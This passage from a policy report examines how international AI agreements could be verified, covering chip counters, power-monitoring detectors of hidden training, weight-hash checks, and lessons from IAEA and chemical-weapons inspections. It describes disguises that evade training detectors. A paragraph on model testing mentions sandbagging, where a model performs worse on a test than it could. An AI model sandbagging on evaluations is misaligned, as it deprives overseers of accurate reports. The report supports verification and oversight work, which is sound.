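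| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | A state determined to hide violations | Six layers based on chips, external devices and people |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | A state whose military and intelligence agencies also use the computers | Purpose-built verification hardware on site, plus a mutually verified data centre |

Scher and Thiergart rely most on access, using on-site inspectors in place of technology that is not ready. They therefore think many agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon.

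Harack and colleagues are less hopeful. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if an agreement took effect today. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, so small data centres need checking too, and that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assume that a treaty might have to cover computers holding military secrets. A government might let foreign inspectors walk through a commercial data centre but not one that its intelligence service uses, and Scher and Thiergart's substitute for missing technology would then be unavailable.

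Baker and colleagues rely on redundancy, with six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance alone once it is fully built. Chip features could leave the smallest margin of error, but inspectors might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips. The methods based on people could start soonest, but their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

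If three layers each miss a violation 30% of the time, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time when their failures are independent, but 30% of the time when the same flaw causes every failure. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as "largely independent", but the taps and the sensors both depend on trusted clusters to analyse what they record. A state that secretly compromised those clusters could weaken two layers at once. Baker and colleagues also expect that it will be possible to circumvent both the chip-based layer and the external devices until research makes substantial progress.

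### Products, prototypes and ideas

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, shows how much of this equipment exists. Its ratings come from a review of published work rather than trials, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The table lists the mechanisms most relevant to declared sites.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | On-site inspection; cloud companies' billing records; rough power monitoring; software that sorts workloads when the operator cooperates |
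| Near term, needing engineering but no basic research | Chip registers; location checks by software; reports signed by existing chip security features |
| Plausible, but without a working prototype | Operation counters secure enough for a treaty; proof of training; tamper-proof processors that supervise AI chips; signed reports that a state could not fake |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments sign a cryptographic approval; limits on networking built into chips |

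The methods that a treaty most needs, such as operation counters, are mostly in the third row. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software can interfere with them. One alternative would place thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each of which would stop part of the chip when an authorised allowance runs out. With 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for defences against an attacker who measures or disturbs the chip's power supply.

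Another option is to place a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases its secrets if somebody opens it. It would monitor the data and instructions passing in and out of the chip and could produce signed records of them. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that one version could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed the idea among those without a working prototype, and cited its designers' view that strong physical security could take several years.

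Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have counters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can require such features most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this concentration may end before the counters are developed.

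Confidential Computing is further along, because chip companies already sell it. This feature runs an approved program on encrypted data in an isolated part of the chip and signs the result, so an inspector can test an owner's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. However, manufacturers built the feature mainly to protect cloud customers, and it offers little protection against an owner who can take the chip to a laboratory. According to Ansari, versions for AI chips also did not yet work across several chips, while frontier training uses thousands.

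The security a chip needs depends on who might attack it. A company trying to avoid a reporting rule will mostly look for weaknesses in software. A state can open a chip, edit its circuits and extract its keys, but doing this to thousands of chips is implausibly expensive. Ansari therefore argues that the hardware can be breakable as long as an attack leaves traces that inspectors can find. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture is a harder problem because it would affect every chip. The United States and China would each have reason to fear one in chips from the other's companies. Checking a scanned chip against its published design could address this, but Baker and colleagues also list that as unsolved.

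### Telling training from ordinary use

Many proposed rules restrict training but allow people to keep using existing models. The two leave different physical traces. To answer a question, a model passes data through its weights once for each piece of output. Training also works backwards through the model to find which weights to change, and then changes them. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study that measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training. Researchers have published several relevant tests since.

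The broadest of them uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine signals once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the software to recognise them. Accuracy on disguises the software had not seen before averaged 92.2%, but it stayed below 90% for five of the 20 families of disguise, and the worst result was 43%. The software also wrongly flagged about 3% of runs that were not training. At a site with 100,000 chips doing permitted work, checking each chip once a day would produce about 3,000 false alarms daily. The method also requires a guarantee that the owner has not altered the readings, which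 is one of the things Ansari found missing.

An external sensor avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, using 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing, and 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. Their detector separated training, ordinary model use and other computing with 97% accuracy. For three of the four disguises, it detected the training at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise.

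The fourth disguise was harder to detect. It trained only a small set of added weights and mixed these brief updates into long stretches of ordinary use. The detector caught it 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the short dip in power when the weights change raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the detector would catch a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which a cheater would have to make up for with more chips or more time.

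These detectors all learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught software to recognise only the declared work and flag everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model. In continuous monitoring, the software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours, and only about half an hour was declared model use, which is too little to show how often a busy site would set off false alarms. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training.

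The system's weak point is the reference recording. When the recording left out one kind of declared work, the software usually raised constant alarms, which made the problem obvious. A corrupted recording was more dangerous. Adding 18 five-second pieces of training to the 340 pieces that set the alarm threshold made the software miss the best-hidden training run completely, without any extra alarms on honest work. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recording being made and then test the monitor with examples of forbidden work. When the recording came from a single session, the software also wrongly flagged 29% of the same work when the chip did it on other days.

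A power meter for a whole building would be much cheaper to install than one for every chip. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute observations, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective of eight disguises varied the amount of work in each step and avoided detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

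In small-scale experiments, training disguised this way needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If the increase were similar at full scale, the 29,000-chip run would need between 56,000 and 106,000 chips. However, the power data came entirely from a model of a data centre, and the researchers had to choose what ordinary use would look like. The detector also flags other work with a similar rhythm.

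The tests are some evidence that sensors can catch careless cheating and make careful cheating harder. None was run in a real data centre running a frontier model, or against a state that had months to study the detector. Nobody has shown that a signal that is clear on one chip stays clear when a site runs hundreds of different jobs.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a way to restrict training without identifying it, which is to divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. Text questions and answers would fit through the slow connection, but the data that groups must exchange to train a large model together would not. This requires changes to the cabling but no access to the owner's code. The weakness is that developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari cites projects that have trained models of up to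 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, including one that exchanged results only every 38 minutes.

Even perfect detection of large training runs would miss later improvements to a finished model, because further training typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original run. If the rule were widened to cover all training, inspectors would have to find much smaller jobs, and the sampling and power methods work worst on those.

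### Which model did the inspectors test?

Where rules require safety tests, an owner could submit a harmless model for testing and then run a more dangerous one. Inspectors can partly guard against this by recording the hash of the weights they tested and comparing it with the hash of the loaded weights, as reported by the chips that serve users. Scher and Thiergart propose running both the test and the everyday service in the same kind of protected environment, so that the owner could not fake the report. The hash should also cover the surrounding software, since the same weights can behave differently with other instructions or without a safety filter.

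Inspectors could also pick a few answers that users received and repeat the calculations in the trusted cluster. The results should differ if the operator used a different model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation, for a party that has the correct weights. The operator commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, and the checker tests one randomly chosen path through them instead of repeating everything. In experiments, the check detected two ways of forging these values, though this doesn't prove it would detect every forgery. Kimpson and colleagues cite a warning that an operator can pass a related check, a mathematical proof of inference, with a "hollow" model and little computation.

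All of these methods establish which model the inspectors tested, but the test results may still mislead them. Harack and colleagues include sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it could, among the open-ended challenges of evaluation. Owners would also like to see the test questions in advance to check that they won't extract secrets, but an owner who has seen them can prepare the model to pass. Baker and colleagues propose letting only a pass or fail result leave the protected environment, so that even a question designed to extract secrets could reveal very little.

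### Copies on private machines

Every check so far depends on the model being in a building that inspectors can enter. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run it on far fewer. Baker and colleagues' framework covers only large-scale work, and they acknowledge that a frontier model may not need to run at that scale to be dangerous. Power sensors would miss a small job because its power use falls within their margin of error. Chip features and network taps might confirm that the weights remain encrypted and run only on approved chips, if inspectors had them in place before anyone copied the weights.

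The network connection is the obvious place to stop someone from copying a model out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and record all the traffic. The device is meant to catch the results of hidden work as they leave, and does not directly prevent the work. A determined owner could try to hide data in ordinary-looking answers, and the paper notes that the device cannot limit what people hide in users' questions, because the questions are so varied. A strict limit on outgoing data would at least slow a thief down. At one megabyte a second, copying out a terabyte of model weights would take more than 11 days.

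Neither measure can recover weights that have already left. Many developers publish their weights, and Ansari notes that nobody can recall or repair a published model. Ansari adds that users can remove or forge information about its origin. Users can also train the model further on a small number of chips. Inspectors could still find out whether a large declared data centre was running such a model, but they would have no record of copies elsewhere.

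## Nuclear safeguards: inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear sites for decades, and people looking for a way to monitor AI often start there, including, according to Lawfare, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the agency's inspections rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each of these states must also bring into force a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens its nuclear industry to inspectors. Safeguards are checks whose objective, according to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means moving material from peaceful use to weapons. The IAEA defines both "timely" and "significant" numerically.

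### Counting nuclear material

A state begins by declaring the design of each facility and the material in it. Inspectors compare the design with the actual building, so that they know where material could enter or leave. The operator must then periodically count and measure everything on the site and send the IAEA an itemised list of the type, amount, form and location of the material. Inspectors check the list with a simple sum:

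unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. It should end the year with 510 kg. If the year-end count is 504 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. If the operator can measure the 800 kg only to within 1%, the error could be 8 kg, about enough for a weapon. Fuel rods are easier to check because inspectors can count them one by one.

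Measuring all the material at every visit would take too long, so inspectors put seals on containers that nobody should need to open, and cameras in places where material moves. An intact seal is evidence that the contents have not changed since the last count. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If inspectors lose it, they have to measure the material again and find out what happened in the meantime.

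The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists several ways an operator could cheat, such as exaggerating shipments, replacing missing fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors test samples to catch this. The 2001 edition gave the detection probabilities used in planning these samples as 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". The IAEA usually accepted a false alarm rate of 5% or less. Even a well-established inspectorate therefore aims for a reasonable chance of detection rather than certainty.

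### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA used conversion times to set its timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion.

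| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as a pure chemical compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

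Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The agency's inspection goals determine how often inspectors visit. Inspectors need to check stored plutonium about once a month, but can leave up to a year between checks on low-enriched uranium, because a state would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

The goals do not guarantee enough time to respond. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly visit could have weapon parts ready about 20 days before the next one. Transport and assembly would take more time, but other governments would still have to agree on a response very quickly. The monthly goal is a compromise between how quickly a state could commit a violation and how many visits states will accept and pay for.

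### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre where inspectors had been checking the declared material. They had seen little wrong because their routine visits covered only that material. They had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but the main problem was that it was incomplete.

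In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. Some measures fitted within existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples, including dust, at places inspectors were already entitled to visit, and checking them for traces of undeclared work. Other measures required states to grant new legal powers. These went into the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. A state that accepts the protocol reports more about its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit locations beyond its declared facilities.

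States had to accept the protocol one at a time, and some still have not. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, 27 years later, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61, it could confirm the peaceful use of declared material only, and was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. It was also limited to declared material in 31 states, including Brazil and Egypt, that had a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force. Three NPT members had no safeguards agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and inspectors see only particular facilities there.

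A state that accepts the protocol can receive fewer routine checks at some declared sites once the IAEA has concluded that it has no undeclared nuclear activities. The IAEA can reduce these checks because a state without a secret processing plant would need longer to use any diverted material. An AI agreement could similarly offer fewer visits to declared data centres to a party that lets inspectors search for undeclared ones.

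The most important gap for AI is that safeguards have never obliged the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, to accept the kind of inspection that an AI agreement would require. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they have voluntary-offer agreements, under which they choose what to place under safeguards. When planning safeguards for such states, the IAEA even considers that they might withdraw material without notifying the agency.

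### Staff, money and votes

The IAEA does all this with a fairly small staff. It reported in 2022 that its safeguards department had about 870 people, including some 275 inspectors who regularly visited sites. They covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about five per inspector, and in 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals. The upper estimate given earlier for the number of data centres drawing more than 10 MW is similar, at 1,325. An inspectorate of this size could therefore plausibly visit all large data centres, although checking what their chips compute might take more people per site.

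Paying for inspections is partly a political problem. In August 2025 the IAEA estimated that applying the Additional Protocol in Iran and verifying the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme cost €10.4 million a year. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million of this, and pledges would fund the work on the deal only until the end of January 2026. A monitoring system that has to work for decades would be more secure if less of its budget depended on such short-term pledges.

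*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency is governed. Its Board of Governors has 35 member states. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with attention to regional balance. The Board chooses the director general by a two-thirds majority, subject to the conference's approval. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

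The agency also helps its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, which gives states a reason to join. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states that join an AI agreement could similarly receive useful AI applications. It would be hard to choose applications that are valuable enough to attract states but don't help them build the systems the agreement restricts.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

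Iran's case shows how much safeguards depend on the inspected state's cooperation. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work that inspectors had not found. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. The agency's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. In the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran gradually reduced its compliance. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the protocol.

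On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) and later news reports describe how the agency's access changed.

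| Date | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| Before February 2021 | Declared facilities and, under the protocol, other locations |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared facilities, but no other locations under the protocol |
| End of June 2025 | Nothing; the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety |
| November 2025 | Many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit |
| 28 February 2026 | Nothing; new American and Israeli attacks had begun |
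| June and September 2026 | The Bushehr nuclear power plant |

An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 set out how full inspections could resume. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution pressing Iran to comply, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

The most serious uncertainty concerns uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the first attacks began, and had verified 432.9 kg of that. The estimated stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, based on the significant quantity of 25 kg. Highly enriched uranium falls under the one-month timeliness goal in the table above, but by November 2026 inspectors had not verified this stock for about 17 months. The Korea Times (2026) reported in June that the agency had called verification "long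 overdue according to standard safeguards practice".

The IAEA still got some information from satellite images. In February 2026 it saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. It could not tell from the images what the vehicles carried, so it asked to visit, and Iran refused. The IAEA also does not know exactly where in Isfahan one declared enrichment plant is, because it cancelled its first inspection there when the attacks began. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there were no signs of Iran repairing or rebuilding its damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

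Iran and the IAEA disagree about who is responsible for the halt in inspections. The agency holds that nothing, including the attacks, allows Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. Grossi himself has said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. The attacks explain why inspectors left and may explain why some sites are unsafe, but not why Iran has sent no report on the material.

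The Board's last resort, reporting a country to the UN Security Council, has so far achieved little. On 9 September 2026 it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the council. The 2006 report led to a series of sanctions resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Board used the same procedure both times, but relations between the major powers had changed. If an AI agency relied on the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto a response to their own violations.

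In mid-November the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

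The agency knew the size of the stock almost to the kilogram until the attacks, and everyone could see when access ended. A similar warning would be useful under an AI agreement, but it would not show whether a party that had expelled inspectors was starting a forbidden training run or merely protesting. Israel attacked declared nuclear sites a day after the Board's finding. The timing does not prove that the finding led to the attack, but governments might still hesitate to give an inspectorate a list of their most valuable data centres, for fear that it would help an enemy choose targets.

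### Which tools could work for AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses and looks for an equivalent of each in model development and in compute. Krawec considers how technically complex each tool would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start, and discusses three of the tools in detail. The paper takes no position on whether the world needs an AI agency of this kind.

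| IAEA tool | Use in nuclear safeguards | Possible AI version | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Collects news, research, company announcements and social media posts twice a day for analysts to check | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Lets states report more than they must, or more often | Developers publish more about compute use, outside audits and incidents | Medium |
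| Physical Inventory Listing | Gives an itemised list of the nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

Independent researchers could build the database without permission from any government or company. Developers already publish reports on their models' abilities and risks, so voluntary reporting would extend an existing practice, but developers would decide how far. The hardware list scores low because it needs an authority that can compel companies to submit it, and none exists.

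These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much cheating it would detect. The tool that Krawec rates lowest is the closest to the basis of nuclear safeguards, since inspectors need an inventory to calculate what is missing. A database of public information could point to a suspicious site, as satellite pictures did with the tunnels at Isfahan, but someone would still have to go inside. Krawec's stronger suggestion is to copy how the IAEA combines its sources. The agency compares a state's reports with inspectors' measurements and information published by others, so a false report has to match both. The earlier comparison of Malaysian and Chinese customs records worked similarly.

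The case of Iran raises the question of whether a tool keeps working after a state withdraws its cooperation, which feasibility ratings do not capture. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into three groups, partly on this basis. The first group, which includes satellite observation, needs little or no access to the suspected state, the second needs the state's approval, and the third depends on rules about the hardware itself. Methods in the first group would be the most likely to keep working during a dispute, but they reveal the least about what a data centre is computing.

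### Why chips differ from fissile material

The amount of fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, needed for a weapon depends on physics. The significant quantities in the IAEA's 2022 glossary are the same as in the 2001 edition. An AI agreement would have no comparably stable number. The thresholds in the proposals discussed earlier differ by a factor of a thousand, and any of them would become outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart use compute thresholds as a stand-in because they think AI safety is too poorly understood to support a more direct rule.

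Timeliness goals are also harder to set for AI, because having more chips shortens a training run, whereas having more uranium does not make the first weapon much quicker to build. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. It would take a hundred days on 29,000 chips, ten days on 290,000, and less than three days at the largest site, which has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. The owner of that site could start and finish the run between two monthly visits. Tamper-evident records might still expose the run later, but by then the model would exist. Inspectors would need to monitor such a site continuously rather than just visit it more often.

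AI chips have no step like enrichment between permitted and forbidden use. Most power reactors use low-enriched uranium, which a state must process further before it can make a weapon. Chips used to answer users' questions could be switched to training a forbidden model without being moved. A seal can show that nobody has touched stored uranium, but a sealed chip is useful to its owner only if it can keep running. Seals could still protect spare chips, cables and monitoring equipment.

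Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. They are separate objects with individual identities, so inspectors can count them exactly, without the measurement errors that complicate accounting for powders and liquids. If 500 chips are missing, the shortfall cannot be explained as material stuck in the pipes. But chips leave less evidence behind. Uranium particles can remain at a site and reveal past work, as they did in Iran, whereas inspectors can learn little about what computers calculated by examining a building after the owner has removed them.

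Accounting works worst for the finished model, because copying its weights leaves the original in place. A stolen kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, but a list of the files in the data centre would still be correct after someone had copied the weights.

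## The chemical and biological weapons treaties: with and without inspection

Unlike nuclear weapons, which need a material that few places can produce, chemical and biological weapons need little beyond the ingredients, equipment and skills of ordinary industry. In this respect they are closer to AI. Two treaties ban them. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, has 193 member states and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since March 1975, has no inspectors. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues reported that it had 187 parties and a support office of three people.

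### What chemical firms declare

The CWC binds governments, but private companies own most of the plants, so each member sets up a national authority to collect figures from its firms and pass them to the OPCW. How much a firm must report depends on the chemical. The treaty sorts the most worrying ones into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry uses them.

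| Group | Example | Civilian use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | A country may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Firms declare amounts above a limit, for most of these chemicals one tonne a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics, in very large amounts | Firms declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
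| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | Most of the industry | Firms declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year |

Inspectors visit some of the declared plants to confirm that they make what the firms reported and no Schedule 1 chemicals. The normal programme is 241 visits a year, but the OPCW planned only 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. It reserved 130 of those 200 for plants in the last row, whose products are harmless but whose equipment may be easy to convert.

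The ban is much broader than the lists, because any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if somebody makes or keeps it for a forbidden purpose. Chlorine is on none of the lists because it is used everywhere to treat water. Routine inspection therefore did not cover it, though Syrian forces repeatedly dropped it on their opponents. An AI agreement could likewise combine a broad ban with a narrower duty to declare, but it would have the same gap wherever a dangerous system needed less compute than the declaration threshold.

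### Inspecting a plant without learning its recipes

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The CWC deals with this through managed access, in which the inspectors and their hosts negotiate on the spot what the inspectors may see. For challenge inspections, the treaty's verification annex lets the hosts remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance or its breakdown products are present. The hosts may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. Hosts who hide something must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what they hid has nothing to do with a violation.

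The inspectors still learn a good deal, and the OPCW has a separate policy for handling what they learn. According to OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the policy is meant to let states demonstrate compliance while respecting their "legitimate concerns about sensitive information".

Managed access suits chemistry because inspectors need to answer only a narrow question. An instrument can show that a sample contains no sarin without revealing what the plant makes. In a data centre, inspectors would need to check the same computers that the hosts would want to log off. The trusted clusters described earlier would serve the same purpose as the restricted chemical test, but nobody has built one.

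### Twenty-seven months to change a list

On 4 March 2018 the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter collapsed in Salisbury, England, after contact with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died. Britain blames Russian operatives, and Russia denies it. The Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov had published the structures of these agents in 2008, but at the time of the attack none of them was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Using one to poison someone already breached the convention's general ban. Adding them to Schedule 1 would also oblige states to declare them.

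| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two groups of Novichoks |
| January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council recommends the change; Russia objects, having made a proposal of its own |
| 27 November 2019 | The members adopt both proposals, Russia's in a reduced form |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty came into force, and it took 27 months from the poisoning. About six of those months were a fixed waiting period that applies even when everyone agrees. The procedure is fast for a treaty because national parliaments do not have to ratify changes to the schedules, but it would be slow for AI. At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would increase almost eightfold in 27 months.

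### Why no state has demanded a challenge inspection

Inspectors on routine visits cannot find a plant that nobody has declared. The CWC therefore allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state gets 12 hours' notice and may not refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours to block the request as abusive.

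The accused state can keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, so it has up to five days from the first notice. Nerve agents can leave traces that survive five days of cleaning, but deleted files may leave none. The largest known data centre could in theory complete a run of 10^26 operations in under three days.

In 29 years no state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection. The allegations against Sudan were a recent opportunity to do so. According to *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026), the United States announced in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before. It imposed sanctions, added more in July 2026, and called on Sudan to give the OPCW unhindered access. Human Rights Watch (2025) urged all members to support a challenge inspection. Several states instead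 asked Sudan for clarification, a milder step under the same article of the treaty. That process was still going on when the members met in late November 2026, and reports of the meeting mention no request for a challenge inspection.

One obstacle is that a request must contain information that supports the suspicion (The National, 2026). A government that relies on spies or intercepted messages may not want to show that information to an organisation of 193 states. At the November meeting, the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, regretted that her staff had not received detailed enough information. She asked states to share what they had, in confidence if necessary, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). Sudan denies the allegations, and its state news agency took her remarks as a sign that there was no evidence (SUNA's *OIAC*, 2026). Her remarks are equally consistent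 with governments having evidence but not sharing it.

An accuser also risks the inspectors finding nothing. Even if the accused state had moved its weapons, it would then have an official result in its favour. It could also retaliate by demanding inspections of the accuser's own military laboratories. Sanctions carry neither risk, and the United States could impose them without proving anything to the OPCW. Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* reports that Sudan complained about this.

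The longer challenge inspections go unused, the more hostile a first request would look. Masterson (2021) recommended that members set a precedent, partly for this reason. It is hard to tell which of these considerations matters most, because governments rarely explain why they did not do something. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations that remain unknown, but it did not deter Syria.

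### How the OPCW came to name the attackers in Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, and the OPCW verified that the country had destroyed its declared stockpile. Reports of chlorine attacks continued. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

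Instead, the OPCW and the UN improvised a series of investigations. In April 2014 the OPCW's director-general agreed with the Syrian foreign ministry on a fact-finding mission, which could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. The UN Security Council then created a joint OPCW-UN panel to name those responsible. The Century Foundation notes that in 2016 the panel attributed at least three chlorine attacks to forces loyal to the Syrian government, which denied them. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the panel's renewal.

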